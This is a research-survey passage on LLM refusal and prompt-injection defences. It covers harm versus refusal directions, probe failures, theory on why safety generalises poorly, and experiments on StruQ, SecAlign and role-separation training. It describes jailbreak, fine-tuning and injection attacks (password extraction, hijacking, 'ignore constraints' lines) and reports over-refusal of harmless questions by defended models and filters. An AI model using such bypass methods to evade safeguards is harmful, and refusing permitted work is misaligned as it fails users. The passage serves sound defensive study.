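The harmful requests Arditi used were mostly ones the models refused, and the harmless ones were mostly ones they answered, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both. (Some guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts and responses, also confuse refusal with harmlessness.) *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates harm from refusal by examining cases where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

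They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and read the internal state h in two places, at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template after it. In each place they computed a score:

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

Each μ is the average state for requests of that kind, so a positive s means that h is closer to the harmful requests the model correctly refused. At the end of the request, harmful requests scored as harmful on average even when the model answered them, and harmless requests scored as harmless even when the model wrongly refused them. By the end of the template, the score instead reflected whether the model was about to refuse or answer. The template also affected behaviour directly, since leaving out the tokens after the request cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

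Zhao and colleagues then computed one direction from each place. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test that would distinguish the two. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted the replies from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

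This test is better evidence of separation than the low cosine similarity between the two directions, which is about 0.1 in Llama-2. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) first concluded from a similarly low figure that refusal depends on something separate from harm, but withdrew the claim after finding that false refusals of alarming but harmless prompts had distorted the comparison.

Fine-tuning attacks also support the view that recognising harm is only weakly linked to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, the models began to answer other harmful requests, but the harm score hardly changed.

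However, the harm score was often not positive when models answered harmful requests without being attacked. The researchers classified a request as harmful if its harm score, averaged over layers, was positive. This test caught 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 had answered without an attack, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. A cut-off other than zero might do better, but with this one, more than 40% of the two newer models' failures look like failures to recognise harm, which a stronger link to refusal would not fix. Persuasion attacks could also turn the harm score negative, while other attacks mainly lowered the refusal score.

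The weak-link view predicts that adding a cue will change the refusal score but not the harm score. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* varied harm and alarming wording separately. Harmless prompts with alarming words had a low harm score (0.23), but the model refused 59% of them. It refused all the harmful prompts, with or without alarming words, so those words were not the only reason it refused.

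The harmful prompts kept their original phrasing, though, and phrasing can also be a cue. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the sentence forms with the most refusals of harmful requests also had the most false refusals. The rates were 100% and 25% for commands, and 98% and 30% for statements. Harmful meaning could still sustain a refusal when the researchers suppressed the influence of sentence form, so meaning and form both seem to contribute.

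### What the failing probes measured

All claims about a harm signal depend on reading it correctly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for harmful input mostly pick up phrasing. They trained probes to separate standard sets of harmful requests from ordinary instructions, with accuracy close to 100%. Then they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy on the altered requests was between 8% and 37% across all the models and training sets in this test.

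All the altered requests are harmless, so accuracy here is the share that the probe correctly labels harmless. A score of 18% means the probe wrongly flagged 82% of them as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the altered requests from two of the sets, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%, so the sentence pattern must have caused most of the false alarms. Alarming words caused others, with the probes flagging 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

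In a different test, however, probes trained on one dataset of harmful requests detected at most 15.2% of the requests in two others.

A probe's near-perfect score on a standard set is poor evidence that the model has a concept of harm. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, scored 94 to 98%, and classifiers using simple word counts usually scored above 95%. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) also found nearly 100% accuracy in every layer of their models, which they took as a sign of shallow pattern recognition.

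### Is the harm concept missing, or only hard to read?

The probes failed because phrasing predicted the label in their training data, which can also make safety training fail. A probe's errors show only what the probe used, not what else the internal state contains or which part of it the model uses when it refuses.

The objection still applies to the refusal and harmfulness directions. Both groups took harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and harmful ones from separate benchmarks, so their directions may partly reflect differences in phrasing. Zhao's question about harm shows that the harmfulness direction contains something that affects a model's judgement of harm, but doesn't rule out that it contains other things too.

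Matched pairs are a better test. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and in a similar form, such as deploying a malicious program and analysing one during an authorised investigation. Probes trained on the usual broad data had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on that kind of data, but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. Within a pair, they still scored the harmful request higher 83 to 93% of the time. But they were useless as filters because, at their original cut-offs, they blocked 69 to 99% of the harmless requests.

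When Schwarz instead trained probes on matched pairs, the probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic in all three models tested, so the models' internal states do contain this information. However, language models wrote the pairs, so the harmless versions may share wording that identifies them as harmless. The vision-language test that crossed scenes with requests was stricter in this respect.

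Other attempts to improve probe readings have had modest success. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) asked the model to classify the input before they read its internal state, which raised the probes' AUROC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 0.04. The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that the probe reads harmfulness itself.

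Asking a model directly whether a request is harmful avoids the need for a probe. In *False Sense of Security*, three models correctly labelled 96.5 to 100% of the requests in four standard sets as harmful or harmless. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm but that probes fail to draw on that understanding. However, they asked about the original requests, not the altered ones, and a model that judged by phrasing could also have labelled the originals correctly.

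So the objection defeats one way of reading internal states and any argument that rests only on high probe accuracy, but it doesn't show that models lack a concept of harm.

### What would separate the two views

Finding a harm signal would not rule out the cue view. A model could have learned about harm in pretraining, then learned in safety training to refuse based on opening words, without using that knowledge. Refusal rates can't settle the matter either because, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, they look the same whether the representation of harm is damaged or only its connection to refusal is.

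A researcher can test between the views by strengthening the harm signal while holding the wording fixed. This should produce more refusals if the signal is linked to refusal, even weakly, and make no difference if the model refuses only because of cues. Zhao and colleagues came close to this test when they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests. At the most effective layer, Llama-3 refused 94% of them, which suggests a working link. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction had a much smaller effect than adding the refusal direction. Because the harmfulness direction may also encode phrasing, the test needs repeating with a direction computed from matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, in which the known cues are equally common in both.

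A second test would be to swap which cues are paired with refusal in the training data. If safety training teaches cues, the swap should reverse their effects. A weak link between recognising harm and refusing predicts that wording can disrupt refusals, but not which words matter or whether they raise or lower refusal. The word "what" has opposite effects after training on VLGuard and SPA-VL, which favours the cue view, although those datasets differ in many other ways.

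The right remedy depends on how well a model recognises harm. Developers need more or better safety data if it recognises harm poorly, but if it recognises harm well, they should repair the connection between that recognition and refusal. When a model recognises harm well but refuses because of spurious cues, more data with the same cues would only reinforce its reliance on them.

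## The view that safe behaviour is harder to generalise than ability

The first two explanations depend on particular faults, either misleading training data or a weak link between recognising harm and refusing. According to the third, safe behaviour would carry over to new situations less well than ability even without those faults. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call one source of this gap "mismatched generalisation", meaning that pretraining covers a far wider range of material than safety training, so a model has abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse.

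*A central AI alignment problem* predicts that when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to fields such as physics and bioengineering, its alignment will prove shallow and fail to generalise with them. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the opposite, starting from a conjecture in research on human feedback that a reward model, which judges responses, usually generalises better than the model that writes them. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model could judge harm well in unfamiliar situations and still fail to act on that judgement.

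Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, doubt that developers can make safety generalise just by extending narrow safety training to everything that pretraining covers. In their experiments, safety and ability were both learned from demonstrations of the same tasks, yet safety transferred less well. They argue that the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the unsafe way does.

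### A theorem about safe controllers

Slutzky and colleagues study agents, systems that repeatedly observe their surroundings and act to carry out a task. The agent learns by imitating a teacher on some tasks, then receives new ones. A safe teacher may avoid a set of banned states, cope with disturbances, or both, while an unsafe teacher does the same tasks and ignores safety. The researchers measure how much the agent's actions differ from its teacher's instead of comparing task scores, because safety requirements can change the best achievable score.

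Their theorem covers a simple case from control theory, in which safety means coping with disturbances:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t

Here x_t is the system's state at time t, u_t is the agent's action, w_t is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. Each step incurs a penalty of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix R sets the penalty for acting and stays fixed, while Q sets the penalty for each kind of deviation and defines the task. For both teachers, the best action is a matrix times the state, u = K(Q)x. The unsafe teacher's K minimises the average penalty under random disturbances, and the safe teacher's K minimises the penalty under the worst disturbances of limited total size. Learning to handle any task therefore means learning how K depends on Q.

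The theorem compares the Lipschitz constants of the two mappings from Q to K. A mapping's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. If the constant is large, two similar tasks may need very different controllers, so examples of one say less about the other. The result is:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c · Lip(K_unsafe), where c = α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖))

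The norm ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. The factor α lies between 0 and 1, and is highest when the slowest-settling part of the system is also the part that actions affect most and at the lowest cost. As ‖A‖ shrinks, c can become arbitrarily large. The analysis assumes that the student has copied its teacher perfectly on every training task, so the difficulty can't come from poor learning of those tasks.

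The proof needs three assumptions. First, the system must settle quickly when left alone, which means ‖A‖ is well below one. Second, the matrices must be symmetric and commute, so that the system splits into independent one-dimensional parts. Third, in the part that determines α, the state must carry over from one step to the next and disturbances must have some effect.

In a one-dimensional example with A = 0.5 and B = R = 1, half of any displacement remains after each step. For small Q, the standard formula for the unsafe controller gives K ≈ −0.67Q, while the formula in Slutzky and colleagues' proof gives K = −2Q for the safe one. The same change in the task therefore moves the safe controller three times as far. The difference arises because random pushes partly cancel out, while the worst disturbance is a steady push in one direction, whose effects add up (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2).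 This system settles too slowly to meet the theorem's first assumption, so the effect doesn't seem to require that assumption, even though the proof does.

The theorem does not guarantee that the safe mapping is steeper when c is below one, and c can exceed one only if ‖A‖ is below 0.5. In simulations, however, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe mapping, including in 90 runs with random systems that did not have to meet the assumptions.

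A steeper mapping is also not always harder to learn. Doubling every output doubles the Lipschitz constant but does not make the mapping harder to learn to within a given percentage error. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is a stand-in for difficulty. Their control experiments avoid the scaling problem by measuring error relative to the size of the teacher's output.

### Imitating safe and unsafe teachers

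The table shows the students' errors in imitating their teachers. For the linear system and the quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors), the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the percentage of the student's actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
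|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids banned regions | 0.006% | 1.45% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.007% | 1.94% |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

In the quadcopter simulation, each task was a target position. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and the other had trained against an adversary that could push the craft with a force of up to 20% of its weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were then tested on 10 new ones. On the new targets, the safe teachers' students had about six and eight times the error of the unsafe teacher's student.

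The cube result may partly reflect missing information. The student received the craft's state and its target but no map of the cubes, so a route to a new target could pass cubes that no demonstration had revealed. The missing map can't explain the larger error in the disturbance experiment, which had no cubes. A student can deviate from its teacher without hitting anything, so neither figure is a count of accidents.

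The customer-records experiment used models closer to the chat models discussed so far. The teacher, GPT-5.2, created and updated records in a web application, either with seven safety rules in its prompt (the safe teacher) or without them (the unsafe teacher). The rules required it, for example, to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number with the wrong number of digits. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, learned from the teacher's actions without seeing the rules. It was trained on 24 kinds of task and tested on six new ones. Its error rose on the new tasks by 9.5 percentage points when it had learned from the safe teacher, and by 1.2 points when it had learned from the unsafe one.

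This experiment removed one possible shortcut cue. Wherever a field could hold an invalid value, the researchers made it invalid at random 40% of the time. The student had to look at the value itself, because the kind of task did not predict whether it was invalid. The values may still have contained simpler cues, such as the ending ".test" on a fake email address.

The 9.5-point rise is hard to interpret because the exact-match measure counts a sensible warning in different words as an error. The safe teacher's demonstrations contain 2,673 actions and the unsafe teacher's 2,349, so about 12% of the safe teacher's actions are additional steps. If the student worded most of its warnings on new tasks slightly differently, that could explain the whole rise. The share of safety rules broken would be a better measure of whether safety had failed to transfer.

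*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) reports a similar failure in agents that learned without language or imitation. The researchers trained agents to recommend insulin and meals to simulated diabetes patients, using eight reinforcement-learning algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Agents that kept within the limits on the training patients often broke them on new patients, whose bodies responded differently. The agents worked from glucose readings and insulin and meal histories, so no opening word or template could have caused the failure.

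However, Kwon and colleagues' main measure, the time a patient's glucose stays in a healthy range, reflects both task success and safety. Their results therefore show that safety can fail on new patients, but not that it transfers worse than ability. They also added a filter that predicted patients' glucose and discouraged dangerous recommendations. Without retraining the agents, this raised time in the healthy range by 13 to 14% for two strong algorithms. The filter adapts its predictions to each patient, so the agents may have failed partly because they did not adapt enough.

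### Data that fit more than one rule

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue more generally that training data can never settle how a model will behave on new inputs. They imagine a condition E that holds throughout training but stops holding once people use the model, and they define "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the data support both rules equally. They argue that most jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safety training) exploit a condition of this kind.

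The argument rests on the No Free Lunch result, which Ebtekar and colleagues prove by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the training data label m of the inputs. Then k^(n−m) rules fit the data, and for any new input, equally many of these rules give each label. For example, if there are 20 possible requests and 10 have been labelled "refuse" or "answer", 1,024 rules fit. For any of the other 10 requests, 512 of these rules give "refuse" and 512 give "answer". Experience with earlier problems doesn't solve this, because learning how to learn from experience is itself a learning problem.

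Learners don't choose at random among the rules that fit their training data. If they did, safe behaviour on new requests would be a matter of luck. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function that maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0, although in arithmetic modulo 19 a cubic formula also fits and gives 9. Both formulas fit the data equally well, so the preference for one must come from the learner. Neural networks also tend towards some rules over others, for example through a bias towards simpler ones.

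Ebtekar and colleagues propose an ideal learner that prefers rules with short descriptions, given the information it already has. It predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible programs, which can look things up in a store of background information. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, apart from a fixed constant, another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the store lacks. No computer can run this learner, but they cite early evidence that large AI models roughly approximate it.

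For such a learner, "saferous" should usually take longer to describe than "safe", because it also has to specify E and the dangerous behaviour. The ideal learner would therefore favour "safe" over "saferous". A more serious competitor is a rule such as "refuse anything that begins with 'share'", which is shorter than both unless pretraining has already made harm easy to specify. The argument therefore shows that a learner's preferences and background knowledge determine which of the rules that fit the training data it adopts, not that shortcuts are unavoidable.

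It also gives a way to tell whether a mistake comes from the data or the algorithm. Ebtekar and colleagues apply it to classifiers that recognise water birds by the water behind them. Developers need to supply more information if the ideal learner would make the same mistake; otherwise, a better algorithm might avoid it with the same data. VLGuard contains exceptions to the rule of answering only queries that begin with "What", but none to the rule of refusing whatever begins with "share", so only the learner's preferences or background knowledge could count against the second rule.

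The argument applies to ability as much as to safety, since a model trained on correct sums could also have learned to be correct only while E holds. On its own, then, the argument gives no reason to expect safety to transfer worse. That difference would need another cause, such as the narrower range of safety data or the more complicated link between a task and its safe execution.

### Failure after the cues are balanced

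Suppose developers balance the data so that each opening word and template appears as often in harmful requests as in harmless ones. If cues were the only problem, refusals should then carry over to new tasks about as well as ability does. The third explanation predicts that refusals will still carry over less well than ability, even though none of the balanced words can trigger or suppress them.

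The errors should also go in one direction, unlike those from a shortcut cue. On inputs to which safety training doesn't generalise, the model would answer harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, so the attack success rate should rise without a matching rise in false refusals.

To test this view, researchers would have to hold out whole kinds of task from training, since new wordings of familiar tasks would not show whether safety transfers. They would also have to measure ability on the same held-out tasks, as Slutzky and colleagues did by training a second student on an unsafe teacher, because otherwise a general drop in performance could look like a failure of safety. If safety still generalised worse than ability, spurious cues could still explain the gap, because researchers can balance only the cues they know about.

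## Does the cue itself cause the behaviour? Controlled tests on text models

It is hard to prove that a cue causes refusals when the cue is part of a harmful request, because rewording the request may also change how harmful it seems. Defences against prompt injection allow a cleaner test. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model follow them instead of the user's request. Researchers can test the defences on harmless text, and move it or change a word without changing its meaning. Every rejection is then an error, and any change in the error rate must come from the position or the word.

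*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) divides these defences into prevention, which makes the model ignore injected instructions, and detection, which screens text before the model acts on it. Two well-known prevention methods fine-tune the model. *StruQ* (2024) puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the trusted part. *SecAlign* (2024) uses preference optimisation on inputs that contain an injected instruction, training the model to prefer a response to the legitimate instruction over a response to the injected one.

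In the standard attack that Jia and colleagues describe, the trusted instruction comes first, followed by the data, a separator (often a stock phrase) and the injected instruction. A model trained on examples in this fixed order could reject whatever comes last, or whatever contains the stock phrase, regardless of who wrote it.

### Two harmless questions in one prompt

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether defences rely on three cues: position, words common in attacks, and unfamiliar topics. They expect a model to rely on a surface feature φ of a prompt x when

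I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

Here z is the label, "attack" or "benign", and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. This condition can't hold if the labels are correct, because the intent then determines the label. A cue can at most be as informative as the intent, which happens when it occurs in every attack and in no benign example. The formula leaves out how easily the model can extract each feature, which Hermann and colleagues call availability, and availability would favour the cue if the two were equally informative.

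For the position test, the researchers used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They paired unrelated questions at random and told the model to answer both. The table shows how often each model gave no usable answer, which they count as a refusal, and how often it answered correctly.

| Model | Defence | Refusals, first question | Refusals, second question | Accuracy, first question | Accuracy, second question |
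|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

Llama-3 tuned with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the untuned model. The questions were paired at random, so the second ones were no harder on average. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, the tuned model's refusal rate rose from 14% to 66%.

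However, the Llama prompt put the second question in a separate slot labelled as input. StruQ trains models to ignore instructions in the data part of a prompt, so the slot could have caused the refusals instead of the position. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same part, so its results are better evidence about the effect of position. With that prompt, refusals still rose from 2.4% to 62.2% with StruQ and from 1.1% to 89.6% with SecAlign.

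The broad definition of a refusal also includes silence, so a model counted as refusing the second question might simply have learned to do one task per prompt and then stop, without treating that question as suspicious. Li and colleagues also found that StruQ made Llama-3's outputs much shorter, which fits this explanation. This would still be a shortcut, but a different one from distrusting later text. Asking the models to answer only the second question would help distinguish the two.

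The paper is also unclear about the untuned models. According to its appendix, their figures come from questions asked on their own, so the comparison with the tuned models may mix the effect of the defence with the effect of adding a second question. A follow-up experiment avoids this problem for one defence by giving untuned Mistral and its StruQ version the same 173 prompts, each with five MMLU questions. The untuned model kept answering at every position, while the tuned model's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

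These errors don't fit the third explanation, which predicts successful attacks on unfamiliar prompts, not refusals of harmless questions.

Order also affects models that have had no special training against injections. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on conflicting instructions, keeping the text fixed and changing how the model received it. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either one, compared with 23 to 63% when they were in separate messages. A model has to drop one of two conflicting instructions, but Li's questions were compatible and untuned Mistral answered both. Defence training therefore seems to have made position matter even when the model did not have to choose.

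### Words that are common in attacks

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words that often occur in prompt injections, such as "ignore". One popular filter weighted "ignore" so heavily that it classified a harmless sentence as an attack. Li and colleagues used the 113 NotInject prompts that each contain three of these trigger words.

The tuned models had to say whether each prompt was an injection, not carry it out, so a "refusal" in this test means wrongly judging a prompt to be an injection. Untuned Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8 of the 113 prompts, compared with 14 for the StruQ version and 18 for the SecAlign version. Untuned Mistral flagged 3, the StruQ version 17 and the SecAlign version none. The defences therefore raised the false-alarm rate by about 5 to 12 percentage points in three of the four tuned models, but not in the fourth.

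The effects look much larger in external filters, guard models that screen for injections. The table shows the share of harmless prompts each filter flagged.

| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | The same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
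| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues say that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from LakeraGuard's rise of 49.4 points between the first two columns, but the prompts contained three trigger words. They also came from a different collection, rather than being ordinary prompts with words added, so their subjects and style may differ too.

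Removing the words from the same prompts is a better test, much like blanking out single words in the experiments on vision-language models. It cut ProtectAIv2's false alarms by 30 points, so the words caused most of that filter's rise. LakeraGuard's fell by only about 11 points, which leaves most of its rise to something else in the prompts. Deepset's fell by 0.9 points, or one prompt in 113. (That filter also flagged two thirds of the ordinary harmless prompts, so it was a poor detector with or without trigger words.)

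A filter might also react to the odd wording that deletion leaves behind. Replacing the trigger words with neutral technical terms would test for this. Li and colleagues describe such a control and say that it did not raise refusals, but their results table doesn't include it.

General safety classifiers also vary in their sensitivity to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite classifier flagged 1.77% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from 0% to 2.65%, and LLaDA-Guard flagged no prompts, regardless of the number of trigger words.

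Injection filters often misclassify harmless text about security, even when nobody has planted trigger words in it. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 872 such prompts from public datasets and wrote another 600. A simple keyword filter caught only 3.5% of attacks in their ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts. A fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier was almost perfect on the ordinary test but flagged 31% of the harmless prompts from public datasets. In one training run, it gave about a third of all the harmless prompts at least a 90% probability of being an attack, so a higher threshold for flagging would not have prevented most of its false positives.

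### Unfamiliar topics

Li and colleagues' third test used topics that are rare in the defences' training data. They averaged accuracy over MMLU, GPQA and a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama-3's average fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign, while Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. The paper gives the SecAlign drop for Llama-3 as 3.1 points, but the averages in the same table differ by 9.2 points.

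This test can't show that unfamiliar topics caused the drops, because it has no familiar topics for comparison. A defence that made the model worse at everything would produce the same result. The test also isn't separate from the position test. According to the appendix, the models received one question at a time, yet five of the six averages match that test's results. The drops therefore seem to include second questions that the tuned models left unanswered.

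Accuracy on the first question in each pair is a fairer measure, because the models answered nearly all of these questions on MMLU. It fell from 68% to 60% and 55% in Llama-3, and from 45.5% to about 30% in Mistral. On GPQA, Llama-3's accuracy on first questions barely changed. The models evidently lost some ability on MMLU, whether or not the topics were the reason.

Jia and colleagues independently found that models tuned with StruQ and SecAlign lose substantial general ability. They argue that earlier studies missed this by comparing a defended model with one fine-tuned on clean data, since both could be equally poor. StruQ also starts from a model without instruction training. If Li and colleagues compared a StruQ-tuned model with the official chat version, the two would differ in much more than the defence.

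Shire and Kim separate the topics better by testing injection filters on medical, legal, financial and programming text, with 250 harmless examples and 250 attacks from each field. DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned classifier, flagged 25.4% of the harmless legal texts but under 3% in each of the other fields. It detected only 43.5% of the attacks in programming, compared with more than 99% elsewhere. An unfamiliar field could therefore lead to false alarms or missed attacks, but medicine and finance led to hardly any errors.

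The legal result varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies flagged 25.2% of the legal texts, almost the same share, which suggests that legal vocabulary was at least partly responsible.

### Telling system instructions from user text

A model could resist prompt injections because it distinguishes trusted instructions from untrusted text, or because it recognises the typical wording of attacks. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual tests can't show which is true, because the attack always appears in the untrusted text.

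In their first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which a developer's system instructions outrank the user's text. In each test, the system instructions told the model to refuse a certain kind of request, such as one for specific investment advice, and the user then made that kind of request. The researchers placed an attack, a line telling the model to ignore its constraints, either in the user's text or at the end of the system instructions. A model that distinguished the two should give the line more weight in the system instructions, and so refuse less often when it appears there.

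The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the line was in the user's text and 99.2% when it was in the system instructions. With 50 cases and ten responses to each, that is a difference of three responses in 500. In the same two conditions, the original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively.

Refusing isn't clearly wrong when the line is in the system instructions, since those instructions then contradict themselves. The change from the original model is more informative. Fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to distinguish between the two sources, but it almost eliminated the distinction the model already made.

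Wang and colleagues then trained models on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks, so the models could not memorise attack wording. In each example, the user's text could be read either as data for the system's task or as a request of its own. For example, if the task is to label a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?", the model should answer "Hypothetical" instead of discussing immortality.

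In the tests, the system instructions made the model check a password. Attacks tried either to extract those instructions or to gain access without the password. The attacks came from the online games Gandalf and TensorTrust, and the table shows the share that Llama-3-8B resisted.

| Attacks | Untuned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with swapped examples | Fine-tuned with a position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
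| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped a great deal, but the model still followed some simple requests in the user's text, such as checking grammar. Similar tasks had appeared as system instructions in its training data. To test whether the model identified instructions by task type, the researchers swapped the system and user texts in their validation examples. The model's responses stayed largely the same, which suggests that the type of task mattered more than where it appeared.

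They then added examples with the two texts swapped, in which the correct response still ignored the user's text, so the type of task no longer predicted which text to follow. Resistance to the TensorTrust extraction attacks rose from 33% to 96%, and resistance to the hijacking attacks from 33% to 72%.

### Moving the key instruction

Even the model trained on swapped examples had learned a second shortcut. Its training prompts all began with the key instruction, which defines the task. When the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the key instruction, the model resisted far fewer attacks. Putting the same sentences after it had a much smaller effect. In a simplified test, where an attack succeeded if it controlled the first word of the response, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when some text preceded the key instruction.

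Added sentences have their own meaning, which could affect the result, so Wang and colleagues also changed the key instruction's distance from the start of the input without adding any. In one version, they inserted blank tokens before the instruction. In another, they left the text unchanged and altered only its position numbers, which tell the model each token's place in the input. In both versions, the model increasingly failed to treat the key instruction as an instruction as the distance grew.

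The second version changed no words, so neither wording nor meaning can explain the failure. The unusual numbering might have disrupted the model, but the blank tokens had a similar effect without leaving a gap in the numbers. These results are stronger causal evidence than Li's experiment with paired questions, where the tuned models may simply have stopped after one answer.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model prioritises the text nearest the start and treats everything after it alike, whether it is from the system or the user. A similar rule could explain why Li's tuned models neglected the second of two harmless questions. Position would then cause both successful attacks and false refusals, although the two groups studied different training data.

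Position may be an easy cue for models to learn because of their pretraining. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models already mark the first tokens of an input strongly but have seen few of the special markers that separate roles in a chat template. Laddha and colleagues also found evidence that the role marker is a weak signal. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 14 models gave precedence to a policy sent first less often when it was in the real system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The system message also contained the tool definitions, which may have contributed to the difference.

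### A gap in the position numbers

Instead of only adding examples against each shortcut, Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the signal that always distinguishes the roles. Normally, if the last system token has position number k, the first user token has number k + 1. They changed it to

k + 1 + d

where d is a fixed gap, and numbered the rest of the user's text consecutively from there. With a gap of 512, for example, a user's text that would have started at 9 starts at 521. Each part keeps its internal order, and an attacker can't close the gap by writing different text, because software assigns the numbers. The researchers fine-tuned the models with the gap in place so that they could learn to use it.

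With the original training examples, the gap raised Llama-3's resistance to TensorTrust extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to hijacking rose only from 33% to 37%. Resistance to one type of Gandalf attack fell slightly. Gemma-2-9B's resistance rose from 70% to 92% on extraction and from 37% to 50% on hijacking. Making the role markers more distinctive had little effect in either model.

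Swapped examples improved Llama-3's results on the TensorTrust attacks more than the gap did. The gap was most useful against the second shortcut. When the researchers combined the gap with the swapped examples and put general sentences before the key instruction, both models resisted more attacks than the versions without the gap. Llama-3's accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96 to 97% with the gap and 98% without it.

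### Does the patching ever end?

Wang and colleagues argue that adding examples against each shortcut leads to an endless cycle. Once the added examples stop one cue from predicting the right response, the model can learn to rely on another that still does. In their experiments, swapped examples reduced the model's reliance on the type of task but left it relying on distance from the start. Adding more examples, with general sentences before the key instruction, reduced that reliance too but did not rule out another shortcut.

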